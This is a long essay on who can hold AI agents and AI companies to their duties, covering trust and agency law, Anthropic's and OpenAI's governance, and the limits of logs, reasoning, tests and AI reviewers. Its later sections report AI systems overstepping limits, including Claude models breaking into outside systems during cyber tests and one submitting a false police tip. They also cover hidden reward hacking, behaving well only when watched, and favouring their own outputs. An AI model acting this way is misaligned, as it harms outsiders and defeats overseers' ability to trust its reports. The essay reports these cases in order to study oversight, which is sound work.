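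Developers often train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Desai and Riedl would add loyalty and disclosure that an AI agent is acting for someone. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* also proposes that an agent explain itself before doing something irreversible. An agent asked to get an urgent document across the country overnight could say that it plans to use a $150 courier because nobody set a price limit, and the user could then set one. For a large payment from the education fund, the explanation should also go to the aunt who serves as protector, since the trust company may be content with a plan that is bad for the children. She shouldn't rely on it completely, because a model's explanation may not match how it reached its decision, as Desai and Riedl accept.

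Good design doesn't give anyone a new right to sue. Benthall and Shekman's questions can help a willing operator comply and an auditor find faults, but they assume the operator already owes a duty.

### A trust in which nobody has the duty

*The Fiduciary Vacuum* (Erskine, 2026) describes a trust in which the operator might owe nothing. A trust company holds a family's business and investments in a directed trust whose beneficiaries are never told about it. The director in charge of investments is not a fiduciary and uses an AI system that moves money without a person reviewing each decision. The deed excuses the trust company for following the director's instructions. Erskine concludes that "no one is responsible" if the system loses the money because of bad data.

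He says several American states already permit this. He also cites a UBS survey of 317 family offices, which manage the wealth of rich families. More than 80 percent expected to invest in AI within two to three years, but that figure doesn't show how many would let AI make decisions for them.

Erskine's trust is a worst case that combines the most permissive rules available, and he gives no example of a trust that has failed this way. The Uniform Directed Trust Act would make the director a fiduciary, and even Delaware would hold the trust company liable for willful misconduct. But someone would have to sue, and the beneficiaries don't know the trust exists.

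Such a trust would be dangerous even without AI, but software can make an odd trade without any analyst or clerk seeing it. Erskine adds that people tend to defer to automated systems even when the results are wrong, and that they have less reason to check when the deed protects them from the consequences. A settlor could avoid much of this danger by stating in the deed that anyone who uses an AI agent to exercise a power over the trust is a fiduciary for what the agent does.

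### What the developers' own rules say

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, and these rules influence whom an agent serves when its instructions don't settle the matter. Desai and Riedl examined the February 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, which set out a "chain of command". A model was to follow the platform's instructions first, then those of the developer who had built a product on it, and then the user's. In one approved example, a shop's assistant declined to sell a customer a competitor's product and offered to describe the shop's own. Desai and Riedl point out that such an agent would in effect work for the shop, and that the customer might not know what the shop had told it to do.

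OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, describes faithfulness as the foundation. Within boundaries that OpenAI sets, and subject to human oversight, a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. Care and harm minimization could still lead a model to consider a three-year-old, but because she gives no instructions, the trust company's wishes would be far easier for it to identify.

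The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude deals more directly with people who give no instructions. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the "operators" who build products with Claude, and the users, and Claude generally gives them trust in that order. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. Claude should be honest and considerate towards everyone else, but it doesn't represent them. If it negotiates for a buyer, for example, it should treat the seller decently without trying to get the seller a good price.

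The grandchildren would be in roughly the seller's position unless the trust company told Claude otherwise. The company could write in its instructions that Claude works for the grandchildren and must not favour the company's own products. That would take only a few sentences, but the company could delete them just as easily, and the grandchildren would never know.

### Who can enforce the developers' rules

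The companies that write these documents also enforce them. They train and test the models, and can rewrite the rules when they choose. The grandchildren have no contract with OpenAI or Anthropic, and a published statement of how a model should behave doesn't normally give outsiders a right to sue. A business customer could argue that the rules were part of what it paid for, but its contract might well exclude that.

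The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that in 2024 it took action against DoNotPay for exaggerating what its "AI lawyer" could do. If a company promised that its agents would never favour paying partners but secretly trained them to favour those partners, the FTC might have a similar case. An ordinary failure would be harder to punish, because these documents mostly describe what a company is trying to achieve. Genasci Smith and colleagues say it is unclear how the FTC will treat AI agents.

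A trust deed can do more for the grandchildren. The grandmother could allow the trust company to use an AI agent only under written instructions that name the grandchildren as the people it serves. She could also require the company to keep every version of those instructions and show them to the grandchildren's representative on request. If the company then deleted the sentence about its own products, it would be in breach of trust, and the representative could sue without proving anything about how the model works.

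## Who can enforce the public missions of Anthropic and OpenAI?

The grandmother's deed can bind the trust company but not the company that built the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, most of whom could not check either company's work. Both have used trust or charity law to give a separate body power over that promise. A purpose trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and a charity supervised by two state attorneys general controls OpenAI's.

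Both bodies are checks on a company rather than on any single AI agent, so neither would notice if the education fund's agent paid the wrong school. But each can influence whether its company releases a model that strangers can easily trick, and agents serving millions of families might then run on that model.

### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

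When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it explained why it thought being a public benefit corporation was not enough. Although directors of such a company are allowed to put safety ahead of profit, normally only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Customers and suppliers can bargain with the company, but people whom a dangerous model might harm have no contract with it and nothing to bargain with.

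In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe the trust they helped design when they were Anthropic's outside lawyers. It is a purpose trust under Delaware's section 3556, with five voting trustees and no beneficiaries. The trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission.

Their main power comes from Class T, a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the directors. At first they elected one director out of five. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), they now elect four out of seven, but one of those seats needs an additional approval, so they may be able to fill only three on their own.

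Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that Anthropic's stock market filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Their position is closer to that of Ponder, who could replace the McLean trust's trustees but not direct them, than to that of an aunt who can veto a payment. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can block important decisions, but Anthropic and its lawyers described only a right to advance notice of certain actions. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous writer, gives two examples from the company's charter, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Trustees who objected would have to rely on the directors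 they had elected, or replace them.

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or when the effort would be clearly unreasonable and far exceed the benefit. If the trustees asked for every safety test of a new model a week before its release, the company might call the request unreasonable and refuse. But the trustees can replace most of its board, while a beneficiary in Vadim Schmidt's position could only go to court.

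Trustees serve one-year terms, and the serving trustees choose their successors but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Zinner adds that a trustee may serve any number of terms. The short term makes it easy to drop a trustee who does no work, or one whose colleagues find her too critical. Nobody outside the trust has a vote on that decision.

### Empty seats

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Only one of them, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still serving in October 2026. That month, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed four trustees and a vacancy. The other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined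 in October. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July and noted that trustees hold no equity in the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar whom the trust had also appointed, was no longer on the list.

The trust has also left one of its seats on Anthropic's board empty. The directors it had elected by early October were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. loops reports that Jay Kreps resigned from the fourth seat in May and that the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by stockholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

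For about five months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others, even though the trust was entitled to a majority. Directors don't always vote in blocs, and this may never have affected a vote. But the trustees could have avoided the risk by filling the seat. A deadline like Cayman's 30 days for a missing enforcer would be useful.

### Who can take the trustees to court

Morley and colleagues explain that either Anthropic or a group of its stockholders may enforce the trust. The stockholders must have held a large enough share of the company for long enough, but Morley and colleagues do not give the percentage or the period.

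This gives the right to sue mainly to people who would use it against too much caution rather than too little. If the trustees elected directors who kept delaying profitable models over minor risks, the company and its investors would be losing money and would have a reason to sue. If the trustees instead re-elected directors who ignored a serious danger, the company and its investors might be making money as a result, and the people in danger would have no right to sue.

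According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google owned 13.4 percent after the November listing. Their shares carry almost no votes, but the trust's enforcement rule, as the lawyers described it in 2023, depends on equity, so both companies might qualify under it. Both also sell computing capacity to Anthropic and benefit when Anthropic grows.

The rule has some justification. Investors who have held shares for years may care about the company's long-term survival, which a disaster would threaten. If anyone could sue the trustees, a competitor might do so just to cause trouble. Still, the public cannot escape a dangerous model the way a stockholder can escape a bad decision by selling its shares.

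The attorney general probably can't fill this gap, because section 3556 is for non-charitable purposes and the usual authority over charities would not apply. Delaware also lets people with a specific interest in the purpose ask for an enforcer, but that wouldn't help much. When the purpose is to benefit humanity, it is hard to show an interest more specific than everyone else's.

### Who can change the trust

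The trust's original terms allowed changes in three ways. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, with the company's directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees, an option Morley and colleagues call a failsafe. The required supermajority was to rise over time.

Anthropic defended this as a compromise. The company wanted a trust that would be hard to dismantle when the stakes were high, but thought a new design was unlikely to be right the first time. It called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to offer the design as an example for others.

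*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how much power the trustees have if stockholders can take it away. That depends largely on the share of stock needed to override the trust. At 60 percent, a few large investors could quickly change the trust, while at 95 percent, anyone holding more than 5 percent could stop them. loops found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the trust needs to see that agreement, and a company that has promised to serve the public has little excuse for keeping it private.

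An overseer whom nobody can remove is also dangerous. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, it accepted an independent board to protect the ice cream maker's social mission. The board's political stands later led several American states to sell nearly $1 billion of pension fund holdings. One critic told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever. Anthropic's investors had reason to want protection from such trustees. A court's power to remove a trustee for serious misconduct would have given investors some protection without letting them weaken the trust when it was working as intended.

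### What the stock market listing changed

Just before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it issued a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class F has no claim on profits but carries "50.1% of the total voting power" on general matters. The founders can therefore elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, while the trust keeps its four seats. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reports that the filing justifies this by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

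If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public stockholders. The founders' share lapses once their company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

The listing protects Anthropic from investors who might want faster profits, but it gives outsiders little new power over the founders. Employees also received Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the people the trust is supposed to check can set it aside if they agree. They may care more about safety than most investors do, but they would be judging their own work.

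The listing made it easier for stockholders to sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. Delaware's corporation law allows such suits against the directors of a public benefit corporation. Those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of Anthropic, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. At the 20 November closing price of $88.91, 2 percent would be worth about $30 billion. A charity with a large endowment could not have bought that much, but it might buy $2 million of shares and sue.

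A suit against a director would probably lose, because the same law protects a director whose decision was informed, free of personal interest, and not so bad that no sensible person would have approved it. This standard resembles the narrow test that the Bermuda courts wanted for protectors. A director who considered a model's risks and released it anyway would usually be protected.

The purpose is also broad, and hardly more precise than the "benevolence and liberality" in the Bishop of Durham's case. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought it gave the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its success. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic's directors can defend turning down a dangerous but profitable contract more easily than an ordinary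 company's directors could, but if they accept it, hardly anyone can prove that they broke the company's promise.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a business under the nonprofit's control. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Fortune, nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overruled them, but they could not run the company without its staff.

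In 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, but OpenAI dropped it in May after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered. In October both attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead. Delaware's Kathy Jennings set out her terms in a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

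Under these terms, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits. Anthropic's directors have a duty to balance the two.

The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to add safeguards and can stop the release of a model even if the company's own risk limits would allow it. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee's powers are much closer to the aunt's veto than anything Anthropic's trustees have, and it can judge the merits of a release as well as its legality.

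The weak point is the overlap between the two boards. When the restructuring closed, every director of the foundation except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was also a director of the company. A person who had approved a launch as a company director might later have had to reconsider it as a foundation director. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two of the foundation's directors would not sit on the company's board, which is better but still allows a large overlap.

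The foundation also received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. Like the Hershey trust, it has much of its wealth in the business it controls, so stopping a launch could reduce the money it has for its charitable work. Anthropic's trustees don't have this conflict, because neither they nor their trust gains when the company's shares rise.

### What the attorneys general can do

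OpenAI must give both attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance, but they do not approve its models. As supervisors of charities, they can also investigate the foundation, demand its records, and ask a court to intervene if it breaks the agreed terms or neglects its mission. If the committee wrongly allowed a dangerous release, an attorney general would probably have to persuade a judge to stop it, and by then the model might already be in use.

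They used their influence effectively in 2025 because OpenAI wanted something from them. Without their review, the nonprofit might have given up control. Since then, OpenAI has had less reason to offer concessions. Outsiders also can't easily tell how closely the officials are watching, because an official who reads a notice and decides not to object doesn't have to announce it.

These offices have the same limits as other charity regulators. Few of them have staff who can assess an AI model, and both attorneys general are elected. Bonta also got OpenAI to commit to staying in California. That protects local jobs and tax revenue, as blocking the Hershey sale did in Pennsylvania, but does little for the rest of humanity.

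### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, claiming among other things that its leaders had broken a charitable trust by pursuing profit. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring before a trial.

OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing because he had donated through intermediaries. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument and sent the case to a jury. She was concerned that accepting it would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce, since large donors often give this way. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury decided against Musk in May. Musk had sought $150 billion.

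The ruling on standing may help other donors more than it helped him. It suggests that someone who gave money for a stated purpose can get a case about that purpose to a jury, at least if the gift was large and the donor can afford lawyers. A verdict against one donor doesn't prevent an attorney general from enforcing the 2025 terms.

Musk was an awkward person to enforce a charity's mission because he ran a competing AI company and, in February 2025, had led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, which OpenAI's board rejected. A rival can be right about a breach and may be the only private person rich enough to pursue it, but a judge would have to make sure that any remedy served the charity and not the rival. In the G Trust case, by contrast, the enforcer before the Cayman court had no money at stake.

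Anthropic has no one in Musk's position, because it raised its money by selling shares. An early investor who feels misled about safety would have to sue as a stockholder.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They cite harm that AI systems have already done and the companies' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

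According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. The practices they object to include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and the development of superintelligence. The nonprofits do not claim a right to enforce Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's charitable purpose. They can bring the same unfair-competition claim against Google and Meta, which have no such trust or foundation. By 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

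Standing will probably be one of the first disputes. Since 2004 a private party has been able to sue under this law only if it lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In *California Medical Association v Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation could meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatened its work. Groups that have spent money responding to harmful AI could make a similar argument, but money spent on the lawsuit itself would not count.

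Even if the plaintiffs have standing, a judge could decline their case. California judges can do this when the remedy would require them to make complicated economic policy, and a freeze on the most advanced AI models comes close to that. A narrower claim would have a better chance, for example that one company released a particular model after finding that it failed the company's own safety tests. The attorney general could bring such a claim under the same law without having lost any money.

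### Can an outsider make either company keep its promise?

| Who might go to court | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Probably no special authority over the trust | Can supervise the foundation and enforce the 2025 terms |
| Stockholders | Can enforce the trust if they hold enough shares for long enough, and can sue over the directors' duty to balance profit and mission | Can sue over the directors' duty to balance profit and mission |
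| Donors | None | Sometimes; Musk reached a jury and lost |
| Other members of the public | Only under general laws, such as the one on unfair competition | The same |

OpenAI does better on this test because an attorney general can enforce its mission without owning shares or getting the company's permission, and stockholders can't vote to take that authority away. Anthropic's trustees are probably the better day-to-day overseers, because they have no money in the company and can replace most of its directors without going to court. But if they become complacent, or if the founders and employees overrule them, nobody whose main interest is the mission has a clear right to object.

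Anthropic could fix much of this without giving up the trust. Section 3556 lets a purpose trust name an enforcer who owns no stock. That enforcer could be a university or a safety organisation that takes no money from the company, with the right to see what the trustees see and to sue them if they stop doing their job. Anthropic's investors could keep the rights they already have.

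## How well can overseers of AI agents detect a breach?

An enforcer with the right to see everything can still miss a breach. The education fund, for example, paid $40,000 to the wrong school and held investments that cost half a percentage point a year too much. The children's representative can examine a log of the agent's actions, the reasoning it wrote before acting, the results of those actions, and its behaviour in tests. She will find the payment quickly if she reads the log, but the investments might look fine in all four sources.

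### Action logs

A log lists an agent's actions, such as the pages it opened, the forms it sent and the money it paid, and when each took place. It is usually the best evidence, especially if the software around the agent records each step automatically. An agent's own summary is weaker evidence, because the agent may report finishing something it never did.

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment.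 By the next day Anthropic had identified all three incidents. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

The evidence of the first break-in had therefore existed for about three months before anybody looked for it, and finding it then took a day. A right to see the log would not have helped an overseer who waited for a complaint before reading it.

Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January. The search covered about 141,000 test runs but left out the batch containing that break-in, which had internet access too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across the batch in August while collecting records to share with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

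Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million logs. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million logs, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is somewhat reassuring, but four cases are a weak test, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen.

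A complete log is also of little use if the overseer doesn't know what to look for. In the same month as Anthropic's first review, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police through their website on unsolved murders, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched a description. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Lund, 2026) reports that the model was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out sending forms. An overseer who checked the log against that list might have found no violation.

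The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. (PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case to Philly police* (2026) dates the tip to 28 July, which would make the time to discovery 62 days.) The police, whose system had sent the message to a spam folder, called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the false tip, as well as cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or worked around limits on what it could reach. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

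The education fund's representative would have a similar problem with the overpriced investments. Each one appears in the log as an authorised purchase of a permitted fund. To see that the agent overpaid, she needs to know what an equally good fund would have cost, which the log doesn't record.

### Written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer can often read it, which can help explain why a model took an action recorded in the log. In one of the July incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In its reasoning, the model had written that such an attack would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

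An agent's reasoning can also look innocent when its action is harmful. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator-level access to a stranger's system and read one person's private information. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87 percent of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody else in only 1 percent. An overseer who searched the reasoning for bad intentions would have found almost nothing. Similarly, if the education fund's agent wrongly believes that expensive funds perform better, it will write a sincere justification for each one.

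Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Developers train models by scoring their work, and a model may learn to score well through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

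The run was small and not part of any production model. By the end, terms related to hacking appeared 61 percent less often in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions had risen by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the signs in the solutions reflect the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have wrongly concluded that it was hacking less.

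Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning. The model in that run kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change. A single small run can't show how large the effect would be in a commercial model. Still, Google has a policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why.

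Other developers may have the same problem. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure. Reasoning can also become unreliable when nobody has penalised it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, trained open models on coding tasks with known loopholes and asked them not to use the loopholes, but the models learned to use them anyway. The reasoning stopped matching what the model did in a run that penalised drifting too far from the original model, but still matched in a run without that penalty. There was only one run of each kind, so the result needs further testing before anyone relies on it.

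An overseer should therefore take an admission in the agent's reasoning seriously but give little weight to the absence of one. She also needs to know how the developer trained the model, and a family's trust company may never have asked. The company could cause the problem in good faith, for example if it had its supplier train the agent on ratings from staff who marked down any mention of the company's own fees.

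### Results in the world

Results are useful because they don't depend on what the agent recorded or wrote. The representative can phone the school and ask whether a grandchild is enrolled there. The school's answer would expose the $40,000 payment even if the agent had described it convincingly.

Small, steady losses are much harder to detect from results. Suppose the education fund's return normally differs from that of comparable funds by about 2 percentage points a year, up or down, for reasons unrelated to fees. Over n years, chance typically moves the average difference by 2/√n points. An excess cost of half a point a year would take 64 years to become twice as large as that chance variation. Comparing the funds' published charges would reveal the excess in an afternoon.

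People who suffer a bad result may not notice it or may not connect it with an agent. The Philadelphia police learned about the false tip from Anthropic, and the organisations whose systems Claude had entered learned about the break-ins the same way. If organisations with computer staff can miss a break-in, a nineteen-year-old is unlikely to notice that a fund she has never heard of is slightly too small.

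### Behaviour in tests

In a test, the overseer knows the right answer in advance. The representative could have the trust company send the agent an invoice from an invented school and see whether the agent pays it from an account with no real money in it. She can test rare situations before anyone loses money. Google ran tests that gave Gemini 4 Argon an opportunity to sabotage safety monitoring. Dragan and Popa report that it did not, although in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading.

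Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model knows or suspects that someone is watching. OpenAI has published examples of models reasoning about hidden tests and monitors. In one, a model considered ignoring an instruction not to use code, reasoned that somebody could see whether it had used code, and decided to comply. An overseer can learn little from that about what the model would do if it expected nobody to look. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

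In the break-ins, the models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. One of them, an internal research model, stopped when it realised that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 also realised this but carried on. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from a few uncontrolled cases, but the cases do suggest that an overseer should find out what an agent believed about its situation before using a test result to predict its behaviour.

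Another problem is that models can behave differently when someone repeats or rewords a request, as Gabison and Xian note. An agent that rejects one false invoice might pay the next, so the representative needs to vary the invoice and repeat the test.

### When one AI model checks another

At one minute each, the 9.2 million logs that Anthropic's first scan flagged would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work to read, so using an AI model was the only practical choice. But Anthropic had Claude review the work of other Claude models, and its August risk report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risks from Claude. Such a reviewer may overlook mistakes that it would have made itself.

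Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They first needed a fair measure of how similar two models are, because two accurate models will agree often simply by being right. Suppose each answers 90 percent of questions correctly, and each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. If their errors are independent, both are right 81 percent of the time and both choose the same wrong answer about 0.3 percent of the time, so one would expect them to agree on about 81.3 percent of questions. Leaving aside a refinement that uses the models' probabilities for each answer, the measure is:

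similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models agree on 90 percent of questions, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A score of 0 would mean they agree only as often as expected from their accuracy, and a score of 1 would mean they always agree.

Goel and colleagues had models grade other models' answers to exam questions. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. More capable models also tended to make mistakes that were more alike. If that trend continues, AI reviewers will get better at catching ordinary errors, but they will share more of the remaining errors with the models they review.

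*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Choosing a reviewer that runs on a competitor's model therefore won't make the reviewer's mistakes independent.

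A second model can be a much weaker check than it appears if it shares the first model's errors. Suppose the education fund's agent misses 10 percent of false invoices, and the trust company pays for a second model that, working alone, also misses 10 percent. If their errors are independent, only 1 percent of false invoices get past both. If the second model misses 60 percent of those the first one missed, 6 percent get through.

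A model may also be lenient towards its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models could often tell their own summaries from those written by others, and rated their own more highly than human readers did. Models trained to recognise their own work better also tended to prefer it more strongly. All these experiments used old models, so the direction of the results is more useful than the exact figures.

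An AI reviewer is more dependable when it has information that the agent lacked. If the representative gives the reviewer a current list of the schools the grandchildren attend, it can check every payment against the list and would probably catch the $40,000 payment, even if it ran on the same model as the agent. If she instead asks whether the agent's investments seem "reasonable", the reviewer has to rely on its own judgment, which may contain the same error as the agent's.

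### People who approve what a system proposes

Many companies rely on a person to approve important actions. At the trust company, an employee might see the agent's proposed payment, a short explanation and an approval button. People often accept what an automated system suggests, so leaving the final decision to a human may be less safe than it seems.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each in a standard category. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong.

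| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They were specialists doing the work they had trained for, so someone approving forty school payments in a morning is unlikely to be more careful.

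Checking whether a child attends a school is easier than reading a mammogram, but an older experiment suggests that people can miss plain facts too. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), volunteers monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that alerted them to events. When the computer failed to mention an event, the volunteers who had it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without a computer. Some also followed the computer's wrong advice even though reliable instruments in front of them showed otherwise.

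The agent's explanation could make this worse. Gabison and Xian warn that AI systems tend to give answers their evaluator would prefer instead of better ones. If an employee usually accepts payments described as "essential for the child's progress", the agent may learn to describe payments that way. A record showing that a person approved 2,000 payments is therefore very weak evidence that anyone checked them. The representative would learn more from how often the employee refused payments and what happened to proposals known to be wrong.

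### When several agents could check

Companies increasingly split work among several AI agents. One might read invoices for the education fund, another approve them and a third send the money. Having three agents look at each payment sounds safer than having one.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. They traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. Putting the agents in a group chat or having them criticise one another did not reliably help. Naming one agent as the safety lead helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team.

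The Uniform Directed Trust Act deliberately allows an arrangement in which a director and a trustee need not monitor each other. These teams drifted into the same kind of arrangement, but without the Act's clarity about who holds each power. The agent that approved the invoice may have assumed that another had confirmed the school, and their instructions may not specify whose job that was.

The study supports naming one overseer in the deed and giving her the task of looking for problems. It is also some evidence against the cheaper arrangement in which a trustee and an overseer check each other. The comparison is limited because a human trustee can lose money or a job for ignoring a breach, and an AI agent can't. Still, the remedy would be easy to try. The trust company could make one agent responsible for stopping suspicious payments, and the representative could then review the payments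 it stopped.

### What an outside reviewer gets to see

An overseer can assess only the evidence she receives, and the company she is checking often controls that evidence. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's own assessments of the risks from its models, with different access each time. For a review in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR five passages it had removed from the public version of a report on sabotage risks and answered more than two dozen questions (METR 2026).

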